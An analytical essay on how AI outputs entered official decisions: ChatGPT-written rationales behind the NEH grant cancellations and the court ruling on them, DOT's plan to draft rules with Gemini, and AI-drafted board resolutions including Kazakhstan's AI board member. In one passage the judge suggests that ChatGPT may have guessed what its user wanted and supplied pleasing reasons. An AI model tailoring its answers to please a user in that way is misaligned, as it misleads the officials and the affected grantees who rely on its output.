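The US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy. In April 2025 its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, objected to cancelling grants where the stated reason was plainly inadequate. He did not know that ChatGPT had written those reasons, and the people who had drawn up the list of grants to cancel overruled him. Within three days, more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million had been cancelled.

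On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, held in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful. Her opinion draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so it shows in unusual detail who wrote the reasons, who approved the cancellations and who sent the letters.

### How the NEH approves a grant

Congress created the NEH in 1965 and gave its chair, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, the power to make grants. The National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the chair and 26 private citizens, must review applications and make recommendations. The chair may not approve or reject an application until the Council has made its recommendation, unless the Council takes unreasonably long.

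The Council has a right to be heard but no veto, because its recommendation does not bind the chair. The equivalent law for the arts forbids the arts chair to approve an application after a negative recommendation, but the humanities law has no such rule.

The Council may delegate its authority to the chair for applications of $30,000 or less. Congress requires the Council to review what the chair does under this delegation, and bars the chair from committing more than 10 per cent of the year's funds this way.

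In practice, panels of outside experts first assess each proposal, and NEH staff then make their own recommendation. Adam Wolfson, who has worked at the agency for about two decades and has twice been its acting chairman, testified that chairs followed the Council more than 90 per cent of the time because they trusted the peer review. A chair who defers that often may add little of her own judgment, but several people who know the subject have already examined the proposal.

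The law covers ending a grant in much less detail. Recipients must report on their spending and progress. If the chair finds that a recipient has substantially failed to serve the grant's purposes, the chair may count this against future applications, stop the recipient using the NEH's name, or require a disclaimer. A federal regulation lets an agency end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Wolfson could recall only a couple of terminations in his career, and in those the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

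McMahon accepts that the Council had no general right to be consulted about terminations. But the law names the chair to judge a recipient's performance and gives no role to anyone outside the agency.

### What Fox asked ChatGPT

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants and programmes connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and some related subjects, but they did not cancel any grants as part of this review.

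On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group Trump had created within the Executive Office of the President, met the NEH's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or grantmaking before joining the administration. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". The day after the meeting, the NEH sent the two men its staff's spreadsheet.

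Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated N/A. He gave ChatGPT each project's short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, include an explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications, the NEH staff's reviews or the projects' websites.

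The prompt's wording made a yes very likely, because most work on history or culture relates to diversity in some way. A yes therefore gave Fox less information than a no would have. The character limit also left no room to explain how strong the connection was.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the breadth of the question alone could explain the results. Someone could test this by rerunning the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a question about each project's main purpose.

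One of the cancelled grants was for *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, told partly through a daughter's attempt to reconstruct her mother's past. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because it addressed gender-based violence and amplified marginalised voices. Fox agreed with this classification under oath.

The Whaling Museum & Education Center wanted to improve its displays on whaling history and design an "inclusive" experience for visitors in a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. ChatGPT's answer was that an inclusive and impactful experience was "aligned with DEI principles", which seems to be based only on the word "inclusive" in the description. The museum's application might have shown whether the word meant more than welcoming visitors, but Fox did not open it.

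Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into spreadsheets, combined them with the staff's ratings, and used the spreadsheets to make the final lists. Each grant had a yes or no and an entry under "DEI Rationale". Neither he nor the government could identify a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation. It spared only about 40 awarded under President Biden, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. By McMahon's count, 1,057 grants ended solely because of a supposed connection to DEI. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had also made clear they were targeting any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

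### The acting chairman's objection

McDonald received the lists without learning that ChatGPT had written the rationales, so he could reasonably assume that a person had looked at each project and written the rationale for it. Had he known, he would have had reason to doubt every rationale. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was getting "pressure from the top". Fox said he would prefer McDonald to stay on their side, but asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

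McDonald replied on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling projects whose rationales made clear that they had no DEI component, and that Fox should let them continue. But he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

Apart from anything Fox and Cavanaugh did, his objection was limited because he was judging the grants by ChatGPT's own sentences. He could catch a rationale that was visibly silly but not one that was false and convincing. When lawyers later took him through individual entries, he disagreed with several more. For example, he said the rationale for a project to digitise old medical flap books mischaracterised the grant.

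The larger failure was that McDonald could not control the result even when he noticed a bad reason. Congress had given the chair power over grants, and the president had ordered DOGE to advise agency heads. At the NEH these roles were reversed. McDonald had the formal authority but only gave advice, and two visitors from DOGE made the decisions.

A veto works only if other people need the holder's cooperation. McDonald might have refused outright, but DOGE barely needed his cooperation. Its staff drafted the termination notices, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom with his permission, and sent them from an email account outside the NEH. On 3 April Fox told him that notices for 1,208 of 1,220 grants to organisations had gone out that night.

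NEH staff were no better informed. The agency's chief information officer told one grantee that he and his colleagues "didn't realize it was happening", and its director of research programmes wrote that "this was not an agency decision".

One version of the notice said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and materially failed to comply with its terms, but DOGE had made no findings about whether individual recipients were complying. The notice mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, and it said that exceptional circumstances made the usual notification process impossible. Kémy Adé could see the false job duties in her refusal letter, but a museum that received this notice could not dispute how ChatGPT had interpreted the word "inclusive", because the rationale was in a spreadsheet the museum had never seen.

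### What the first record left out

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people challenge a federal agency's decision in court. The judge normally works from the administrative record, which should contain everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government first produced 27 documents, all from the NEH, for more than 1,400 cancellations. None explained how anyone had chosen the grants, and none revealed the keyword searches or the use of ChatGPT.

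Part of this gap could be innocent, because the NEH's acting chairman did not know about ChatGPT and the agency's files may not have mentioned it. But the government had to search beyond those files. McDonald's sworn statements had already shown that DOGE helped choose the grants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a history of one of the two lawsuits the court heard together.

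The grantees could seek evidence beyond the official record because they had also brought a free speech claim, which depended on why officials had acted. In September 2025 the judge ruled that this claim entitled them to discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit can demand documents and testimony from the other. The government kept objecting. On 22 December McMahon (2025) found in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the record was "far from complete" and that the government had not reviewed the relevant files in good faith. She ordered it to search the files of every agency involved, including text messages, and to make McDonald, Wolfson, Fox and Cavanaugh available for questioning under oath.

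The government handed over about 3,700 documents in January 2026. It withheld another 96 as privileged, and in February the court ordered it to release those too.

This evidence changed McMahon's ruling on DOGE's authority. In July 2025, before discovery, she temporarily blocked the cancellations on free speech grounds, but thought the grantees had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority. In May 2026 she decided that point in their favour without a trial. By then she had McDonald's email, the testimony about who typed his signature, and a spreadsheet with ChatGPT's answers beside the descriptions it had received.

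That spreadsheet was a better audit trail than most people in this position can expect, although DOGE had not kept it for their benefit. National associations and a group of individual scholars had to litigate for months to get it. One of the scholars, the biographer William Goldstein, had only $10,000 of his $60,000 grant left to receive, and could hardly have justified such a case alone.

### Three grounds for the ruling

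McMahon's first ground was that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants. Congress had given it none, and a president cannot create that power by executive order. In a different case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf".

The government maintained that McDonald had made the decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". If that were true, DOGE would only have advised him. McMahon gave the testimony little weight because the emails contradicted it and because McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. Her reading of the emails is convincing. Still, she rejected his sworn testimony without a trial, and the Supreme Court has strictly limited the type of claim she was deciding, so the government has arguments to make on appeal.

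The judge did not decide exactly when a change in priorities would allow a chair acting independently to end a grant. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports the government's broader argument that it had lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced discretionary spending. Although new administrations change what agencies fund and the Council's advice does not bind the chair, these grants had already been awarded, and some recipients had arranged a year's work around them.

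The second ground was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government does not have to pay for every kind of speech, and its lawyers relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on what federally funded family-planning projects could do about abortion. McMahon answered that Congress had written the funding limit in *Rust* but had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity. NEH grants also pay for scholars' own expression, and officials may not withdraw that money because they dislike the ideas they think it supports.

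On this reasoning, ChatGPT's mistakes did not help the government, because the officials' motive is what counts. They ended the whaling museum's grant because they thought its project expressed a position on DEI, even though the museum may have had none. Cancelling the grants for that reason would have been unconstitutional even if McDonald had read every application and signed every letter himself.

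The third ground was equal protection, which restricts the government's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court held that the terminations used explicit classifications by race, sex, religion and similar traits that had no rational connection to a legitimate government interest. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that DOGE "blatantly used" such characteristics. For example, Fox testified that the Holocaust documentary was inherently related to DEI because it concerned "marginalized female voices".

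### Blaming ChatGPT

The government also suggested that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. The government's lawyers said Fox had used the program only to highlight relevant context in the descriptions and inform the rationales. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, made a grant's relation to DEI the test, and adopted the answers. She compared the argument that ChatGPT was responsible to that of a lawyer who files invented citations and then blames the software.

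This defence would still have failed if Fox had read every application that ChatGPT flagged and discarded the bad matches. ChatGPT's answers would then have been closer to search results, and the final choice would have been even more clearly his. Officials who check the output are responsible for the conclusion they reach, and they are still responsible for relying on the output if they adopt it unread.

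In the Australian tax case *Pintarich*, the tax office escaped the consequences of a computer-generated letter by arguing that no official had made the decision it announced. The US government argued the reverse, that the official named on its grant letters had made the decisions. Both courts examined whether the named official had really decided. This helped the grantees, who were challenging cancellations, but hurt Pintarich, who wanted to rely on a favourable letter.

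### The claim the court did not decide

The grantees had also claimed under the APA that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious". A court can set aside a decision on that basis if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or failed to explain its decision satisfactorily. This was perhaps the whaling museum's most natural complaint, because nobody had considered its project and the reason given was poor.

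McMahon did not rule on the APA claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had indicated that at least some APA challenges to grant terminations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly hears claims for money against the United States. The Authors Guild and the scholars suing with it acknowledged that these orders appeared to rule out their APA claims. The other three grounds entitled the grantees to the same relief, so McMahon chose to wait for a full Supreme Court decision.

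The ruling therefore does not settle whether an agency may rely on reasons that a language model wrote and nobody checked. An NEH chair acting within her powers might, for example, ask ChatGPT which grantees had failed to file their reports, and cancel grants based on its answers. Grantees it listed wrongly could not complain of viewpoint discrimination, unequal treatment by race or sex, or interference by DOGE. They would have to challenge the quality of the decision, and McMahon did not rule on that kind of claim.

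### The remedy and the appeal

McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. She ordered it to rescind the letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Recipients may still have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims to enforce payment.

The ruling came too late to restore some grantees' plans. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a temple theft and the international antiquities trade, said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university. Her grant period was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling.

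The government appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The scholarly associations' separate appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes was due for argument on 29 May, according to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026).

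The government's argument that the case was in the wrong court has some support from one of the 2025 emergency orders, in which Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote and concluded that the district court in that case probably lacked jurisdiction over the grant terminations themselves. McMahon replied that those grantees had sued under the APA, while the grantees in her case relied on the Constitution. She added that the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear First Amendment claims or grant the relief her grantees wanted. If the appeal court disagrees with her about jurisdiction, it could overturn the ruling without considering ChatGPT's role or McDonald's signature.

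## Regulations drafted by a language model at the US Department of Transportation

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to draft its regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. The department's rules include those on aircraft safety, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. When a US agency issues a regulation, it has to publish its reasons along with the rule, often over hundreds of pages, whereas the humanities grantees had to sue to see what ChatGPT had written about their projects.

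### A draft in twenty minutes

In December 2025 more than 100 DOT employees, including division heads and senior lawyers, attended a demonstration. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency tells the public what rule it plans to make. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule.

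The following month the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said "We want good enough" and that the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

Faster drafting is valuable because complex regulations can take years to write, and a new safety requirement protects nobody until it takes effect. The department also had fewer people to do the work, because nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff had left since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. The presenter thought most of what goes into a preamble, the explanation published with a rule, was "word salad".

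Some skeptical audience members told ProPublica that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One said the presenter seemed to expect staff to proofread what the machine produced. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The staff losses also count against the plan, because some of the people who left could have caught Gemini's mistakes.

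The demonstration is poor evidence of how good the drafts would be in real use, when Gemini could work from the relevant studies, statutes and earlier rules. Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulations*, found AI more promising for summarising public comments than for drafting rules, but expected later models to do better. Models have improved a great deal since, so the intern comparison may soon be outdated.

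It is hard to tell how far the department has gone with the plan. A staff member told ProPublica that DOT had already used AI to draft a then unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If that rule has since been published, readers may be unable to recognise it, because agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules. DOT's published AI plans do include software that sorts public comments and detects their sentiment, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

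### Who approves a federal rule

The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) largely restores rulemaking procedures that the department repealed in 2021. It was published in April, took effect on 27 May, and sets out who must sign off on a rule. An ordinary rule needs these approvals, in order:

| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
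| Start | A task force of senior DOT officials | Approves a request to begin work on the rule |
| Drafting | The responsible agency within DOT, such as the FAA | Writes the rule, the preamble and an assessment of costs and benefits |
| Agency review | The agency's quality officer, chief counsel and leaders | Check clarity, technical soundness and legality, then approve the draft for departmental review |
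| Departmental review | Offices under the Secretary, including policy, budget and legal | Comment or agree within 7 days; the agency then has 14 days to revise |
| Approval | The Secretary of Transportation, at the General Counsel's request | Approves or rejects the draft |
| White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) | Reviews rules it has designated as significant, such as those with large economic effects |
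| Public comment | Anyone | Typically 60 days for significant rules, at least 30 for others |
| Final rule | The agency, then the same reviewers | The agency answers the significant issues raised in comments, and the final version goes through review again |
| Lawsuit | A federal court, if someone sues | Can set the rule aside |

The sign-off provisions do not mention AI and apply regardless of who or what wrote the draft, so a rule that Gemini produced in 20 minutes could properly receive every required signature.

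The 30-day target is harder to reconcile with these procedures. Departmental review and revision can take 21 days, which leaves nine for the drafting, the economic analysis, the agency's own checks and the Secretary's decision. The task force's two groups each meet only about once a month, so getting permission to begin could take up much of the 30 days. A senior official can waive or modify this first stage, and the reviewers could finish early. But to meet Zerzan's target, the department will have to hurry the people who check the draft as well as speed up the drafting.

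The General Counsel has the final say on legal questions within the department and sends each rule to the Secretary for approval. Zerzan called for "good enough" while heading the office that was supposed to catch legal mistakes.

### What speed does to the checks

A rule drafted by Gemini would normally still have to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so anyone could read its terms and object. In Colorado, by contrast, programmers changed welfare policy in code that the public never saw. Drafting a proposal faster does not shorten the comment period.

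The internal reviews are more vulnerable. Suppose a legal office can spend 70 hours a week on draft rules. If the number of drafts rises from two a week to ten, the time for each falls from 35 hours to seven, and the office may still approve every draft on time. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, proposes that agencies generate only as much text as people have time to review. It also advises against using a model where checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. A lawyer can readily check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but would struggle to check whether it is consistent with all of them.

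Many more proposals would also overload the people outside the department who read them. OIRA would have more significant rules to review, and a safety group with two engineers can't write ten good comments in the time it used to spend on two.

Sorting comments by software could also weaken public comment, because one comment among thousands may contain the study that undermines a rule, and a label such as "opposes" would not reveal it. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments. An agency could test the software on comments from an earlier rule, as the Harvard essay suggests, to see whether it finds the points that staff had considered important.

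Courts keep all their powers when a language model drafts a rule, and they are good at catching visible mistakes. If a preamble cites a study that does not exist, a challenger can discover this and tell the judge. A court can also set aside a rule as arbitrary and capricious if its explanation contradicts the evidence. But a lawsuit takes time, and the rule may be in force while the case is pending.

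### Dooling on what challengers cannot see

A challenger may find it harder to prove that nobody at the agency thought about the reasons. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, examines this problem in a forthcoming paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). To argue that an agency misused AI in writing a rule, a challenger has to know that the agency used it. Agencies do not disclose this, and generated text can pass for human writing.

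The courts' usual trust in agencies makes the gap harder to close. Kranz (2025) explains in *When Government Gets It Right* that, under the presumption of regularity, courts ordinarily accept what an agency tells them about its process, the material it relied on and its reasons. A challenger who wants to see the department's prompts will probably need evidence that something irregular happened, and the prompts may be the only such evidence. The humanities grantees overcame this obstacle with a free speech claim, which someone challenging a rule on train brakes would seldom have.

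Dooling accepts that the public has never known which employees wrote a rule, or whether an outside interest supplied some of the wording. She thinks this might have been tolerable while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing, but that with AI they no longer can. Contractors had already weakened that assumption. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter warned that relying on contractors could harm the quality of an agency's reasoning, though they recognised that some agencies lacked the staff to manage without them.

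She may be too pessimistic about detection. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* evaluates four detectors of AI-generated text and explains that users need to know how often a detector misses such text and how often it wrongly flags human writing. Suppose AI wrote 20 of 100 preambles, and a detector misses 10 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 80. It will flag 22 preambles, including four that people wrote. That result might justify asking the agency questions, but it would not show whether an official had worked out the reasons before asking Gemini to write them up.

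The presumption is also weaker than it was. Kranz notes that it has come under scrutiny as courts question the federal government's rationales, and a judge who had read Zerzan's remarks might trust DOT less. But those remarks describe the department's general plans and are not evidence of how it wrote a particular rule.

### Help that Dooling would allow

In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling lists ways regulators might use AI. They range from finding regulations that refer to repealed statutes and spotting patterns in data that suggest fraud to generating a whole rule for someone to glance at before publication. She thinks AI has plenty of good uses, but objects when software makes value judgments or supplies the agency's reasons.

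In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) argues that agencies should write their own preambles and analysis rather than hand the job to lobbyists, contractors or machines. She links an official's duty to reason with the act of writing. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write" because setting out the argument exposes a flaw in it. An official who starts from someone else's draft may accept its framing and never find the flaw, so she does not think editing is enough. The Secretary need not draft anything personally, because a rule is the work of the agency as a whole.

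The Harvard essay is more permissive, comparing a language model to a junior employee whose work a manager must review. Senior officials have always relied on fallible subordinates, so the essay would let a model draft prose if staff had the time and means to check it. The experiments on human reviewers partly support Dooling's worry, but they also suggest that it helps to form a view first. An FAA engineer who settles the reasons for a rule and then asks Gemini to improve the wording has done the thinking that Dooling wants to protect. Under a strict reading of Dooling's rule, though, the engineer should still write the preamble unaided.

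Her remedy also depends on agencies following it voluntarily or courts enforcing it. Courts would have trouble doing so because, as she points out, a judge cannot easily tell who wrote the preamble.

### Reasons written after the choice

Under the *Chenery* principle, named after a Supreme Court case from the 1940s, courts judge a regulation on the grounds the agency gave when it issued the rule. If those grounds fail, the government's lawyers cannot save the rule by offering better ones in court. The APA requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) explains that preambles have grown enormously because legal doctrine encourages agencies to set out their reasons there. Judges therefore read the preamble, which the presenter called "word salad", when they decide whether to uphold a rule.

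Suppose DOT's leaders decide to halve the number of brake inspections on freight trains because railway companies asked them to. They then have Gemini write a justification, and it produces forty pages about sensors that detect worn brakes. The department publishes these with the rule, so legally the reasons don't count as given after the fact. A judge will ask whether the evidence about sensors supports fewer inspections, and it may well do so. But the sensors played no part in the decision, which the leaders would have made anyway and asked Gemini to justify some other way.

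This defeats much of the purpose of judging an agency on its stated grounds. The principle gives officials a reason to test a decision before they commit to it, since they will have to defend it on those grounds later. If a model can write a respectable defence of almost anything in 20 minutes, the agency can satisfy the court without testing the decision.

Agency staff also write justifications for choices that politicians have already made. An essay on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that writing a defence can change the writer's mind, and that this effect may disappear if AI writes even the first draft. A lawyer who spends three weeks on the brake rule might discover that the sensors fail in cold weather and tell her superiors. Gemini might find this too if someone asked it for objections, but it is less likely to if asked only for a justification. AI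 drafting could also help, because a draft that took 20 minutes may be easier to abandon. The same essay notes the argument that agencies become attached to proposals on which they have spent a lot of work.

Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's work risks being found to have given a "contrived" reason for a decision it had already made. They point to a proposal by DOGE, the cost-cutting group behind the humanities cancellations, that allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated plan to repeal a regulation. But they acknowledge that agencies may involve people much more than that, which would change the analysis. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, calls such arguments reasonable but untested. They will matter more as models improve, because preambles with fewer factual mistakes will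 give challengers fewer other grounds for attack.

### Asking for the prompts

Federal agencies already publish inventories of their AI uses. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, wants them to disclose AI use in each rule as well. He suggests that people submit comments on a proposed rule asking whether the agency used AI, what prompts it gave, what output it received and how staff checked that output. He argues that the law already requires agencies to explain the assumptions and methods behind computer models they rely on. He concedes that this requirement may not cover every use of AI, but thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes the argument.

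DOT's April procedures might help such a commenter. They require a proposed rule to identify the material "data, studies, models" and other information that the agency considered or used. But "models" here more naturally means economic or engineering models than language models, and the department could say that its prompts were part of its internal deliberations.

Skerry (2026) reports in *Don't Believe the Hype* that the group Student Defense sued the Department of Education in October 2025 to make it disclose how much it had used AI in rulemaking.

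The dated prompts for the brake rule would be more useful than an admission only that the department had used Gemini. A request in March for the evidence for and against fewer inspections would suggest that officials were still deciding, while a request in May to justify fewer inspections would suggest that they had already decided, even if both requests produced equally convincing preambles.

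## Board resolutions and delegations of authority drafted by software

Board resolutions mostly assign powers inside an organisation, such as the power to sign a contract or refuse a payment. Boards often delegate authority this way, and people might not look closely at a resolution again until a payment goes wrong. A language model can draft one in seconds from a sentence or two of instructions.

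### What gives a resolution force

A resolution takes effect because the people entitled to decide voted for it, or signed a written consent where the law allows, and a record shows that they did. Kazakhstan's company law is a useful example because the country's sovereign wealth fund has put an AI system on its board. According to a translation of the law published by the legal database Adilet, at least half the directors must attend for a meeting to be valid. Each director has one vote, and a simple majority of those attending usually decides. Within seven days, the meeting's chair and the board's secretary must sign minutes that record how each director voted on each question. If the company's rules allow it, directors can also vote by ballot without meeting, and they must receive the signed decision and copies of the ballots within 20 days.

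A draft that begins "The board hereby resolves" binds the company only once the directors have properly passed it, however polished or clumsy the wording. The wording matters because it determines what the directors have authorised.

Software that drafts minutes from an agenda might also write that the board approved an item it had postponed. The minutes would then record a decision that nobody had made, like the tax office's letter to Mr Pintarich. If the chair signs them without checking, they become formal evidence of that decision.

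Boards cannot delegate all their powers. Kazakh law bars a company's board from delegating certain decisions to management, including the terms of a bond issue and the choice of chief executive, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Similarly, US law lets the National Council on the Humanities delegate only decisions on small grants to its chair. A model asked to draft a broad delegation might include a power that the board cannot delegate, and even a unanimous vote would not make that delegation lawful.

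Directors who missed the meeting or voted against a decision can challenge it in court if the board broke the required procedure. Shareholders can sue over an unlawful decision that violates their rights or the company's. Neither route helps much if the board followed every rule but passed a badly drafted clause. The directors would then have to notice the problem and vote again.

### Approved unless someone objects

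In this invented example, a building-supplies company requires its purchasing manager to approve every spending request. Staff complain about delays, so the board asks a language model to draft a faster procedure. Under the draft, a request is approved unless the manager objects the same day. The directors think this sounds efficient and pass it unanimously.

The company gets 200 requests a day, and each takes five minutes to check. If the manager works for eight hours without a break, she can check

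480 ÷ 5 = 96 requests.

The other 104 go through unread. A second full-time reviewer would still leave eight unread each day.

Under the old rule, those 104 requests would have waited, because the manager had an approval right and no money could leave until she acted. The new clause gives her only a veto, so the company pays unless she finds a bad request and stops it the same day. A director skimming the draft could easily miss the change, because she keeps the same title, receives the same requests and can still refuse any of them.

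The clause avoids a backlog that would grow by 104 requests a day under the old rule and leave some staff without things they needed. If most requests are for paint and screws, a few mistakes may cost less than the delay. The manager could also check the largest requests first, so that the unread ones involve little money. But the clause applies equally to a lorry and a box of screws, and someone with a dubious request can submit it ten minutes before the office closes. If the board next meets in 20 working days, 2,080 requests will have gone through unread by then.

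A human lawyer could have drafted the same clause, since rules that treat silence as consent are much older than language models, but she would probably have known that she was reversing the default and could have warned the directors. Here the board asked only for speed, and nobody decided that silence should mean approval. The board could probably have caught the change with little effort by asking a capable model to compare the draft with the old procedure.

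The company's records may also fail to show the problem. Its system will list 200 approved requests a day. Unless it also logs which ones the manager opened, nobody auditing her authority later can tell the 96 she checked from the rest.

### Escalation with nowhere to go

Suppose the delegation also sends requests above $50,000 to the finance director but names no deputy. When he goes on leave for two weeks, nobody else has authority to decide them. If the same-day rule covers these requests, a $400,000 purchase goes through that evening because nobody objected. If it does not, the purchase waits two weeks, and staff will be tempted to split it into nine smaller ones, each under the $50,000 limit.

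A clause can also fail because it has no trigger. "Significant requests shall be escalated as appropriate" specifies no amount or event that obliges the manager to escalate a request. She can decide in good faith that no request is significant, and an auditor would struggle to show that she broke the rule.

A better clause would send every request that exceeds $50,000 or involves a new supplier to the finance director, with the chief executive as his deputy. These requests would stay unapproved until one of them signs. The company would then have an approval right over its largest payments, even if small ones still go through by default.

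### An AI member of the board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has appointed an AI system to its board as a digital independent member with voting rights, according to the fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025). The system, called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), joined the board on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven meetings up to the end of the year, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of the fund's annual report. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses material that includes the board's decisions since 2008.

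The fund's managing director for digitalisation said at a briefing covered in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) that each meeting considers three to seven questions, and that SKAI's opinion on each determines its vote. SKAI had voted in favour of practically everything, as had the other members.

The appointment may be unlawful because Kazakh company law allows only an individual to be a director. The country's financial regulator wrote that this applies to every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. The regulator added that an independent director needs professional judgment and bears personal responsibility.

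Samruk-Kazyna relies on a special law under which its board consists of a chair and members elected by its sole shareholder, the government. Ospanov (*AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, 2025) replies that this provision determines who elects the directors but not who can be a director. His argument is stronger, because the special law keeps ordinary company law in force wherever it does not provide a different rule.

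The regulator's letter did not remove SKAI, which Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* web page still listed in August 2026. The fund has since gained a new head, and Kazakhstan's president has called for major reform (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*), so the arrangement could change.

The fund has also described SKAI's role inconsistently. Ospanov reports that the fund told the stock exchange SKAI was an independent director. But the *Board of Directors* section of its sustainability report counts four independent directors among eight members, and all four are people. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* calls SKAI a platform used in the board's work, a description that would be much easier to defend legally.

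### Who answers for SKAI's vote

None of these accounts names a person who is accountable for SKAI's vote. SKAI has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or fine it. The government is responsible for electing it, and the human directors are responsible for their own votes.

Ospanov points out that people have to upload SKAI's documents, set up its part in meetings and sign its ballots. A court might treat this as delegation, and the law forbids directors to delegate their functions. The ballot problem could come up often, since the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee vote. The copies directors receive afterwards ought to show who signed for SKAI. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to consider getting a written promise of compensation in case a court strikes down a board decision on procedural grounds.

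SKAI's vote will rarely change a result. At the end of 2025 the board had seven human members, and when they all agree, the outcome is the same with or without SKAI. If they split four to three in favour of a bond issue, the proposal passes without SKAI. If SKAI votes against it, the vote is tied and the proposal fails, unless the charter gives the chair a casting vote. SKAI could also affect whether a meeting is valid, because three people and SKAI make up half of an eight-member board, while three people are less than half of a board of seven.

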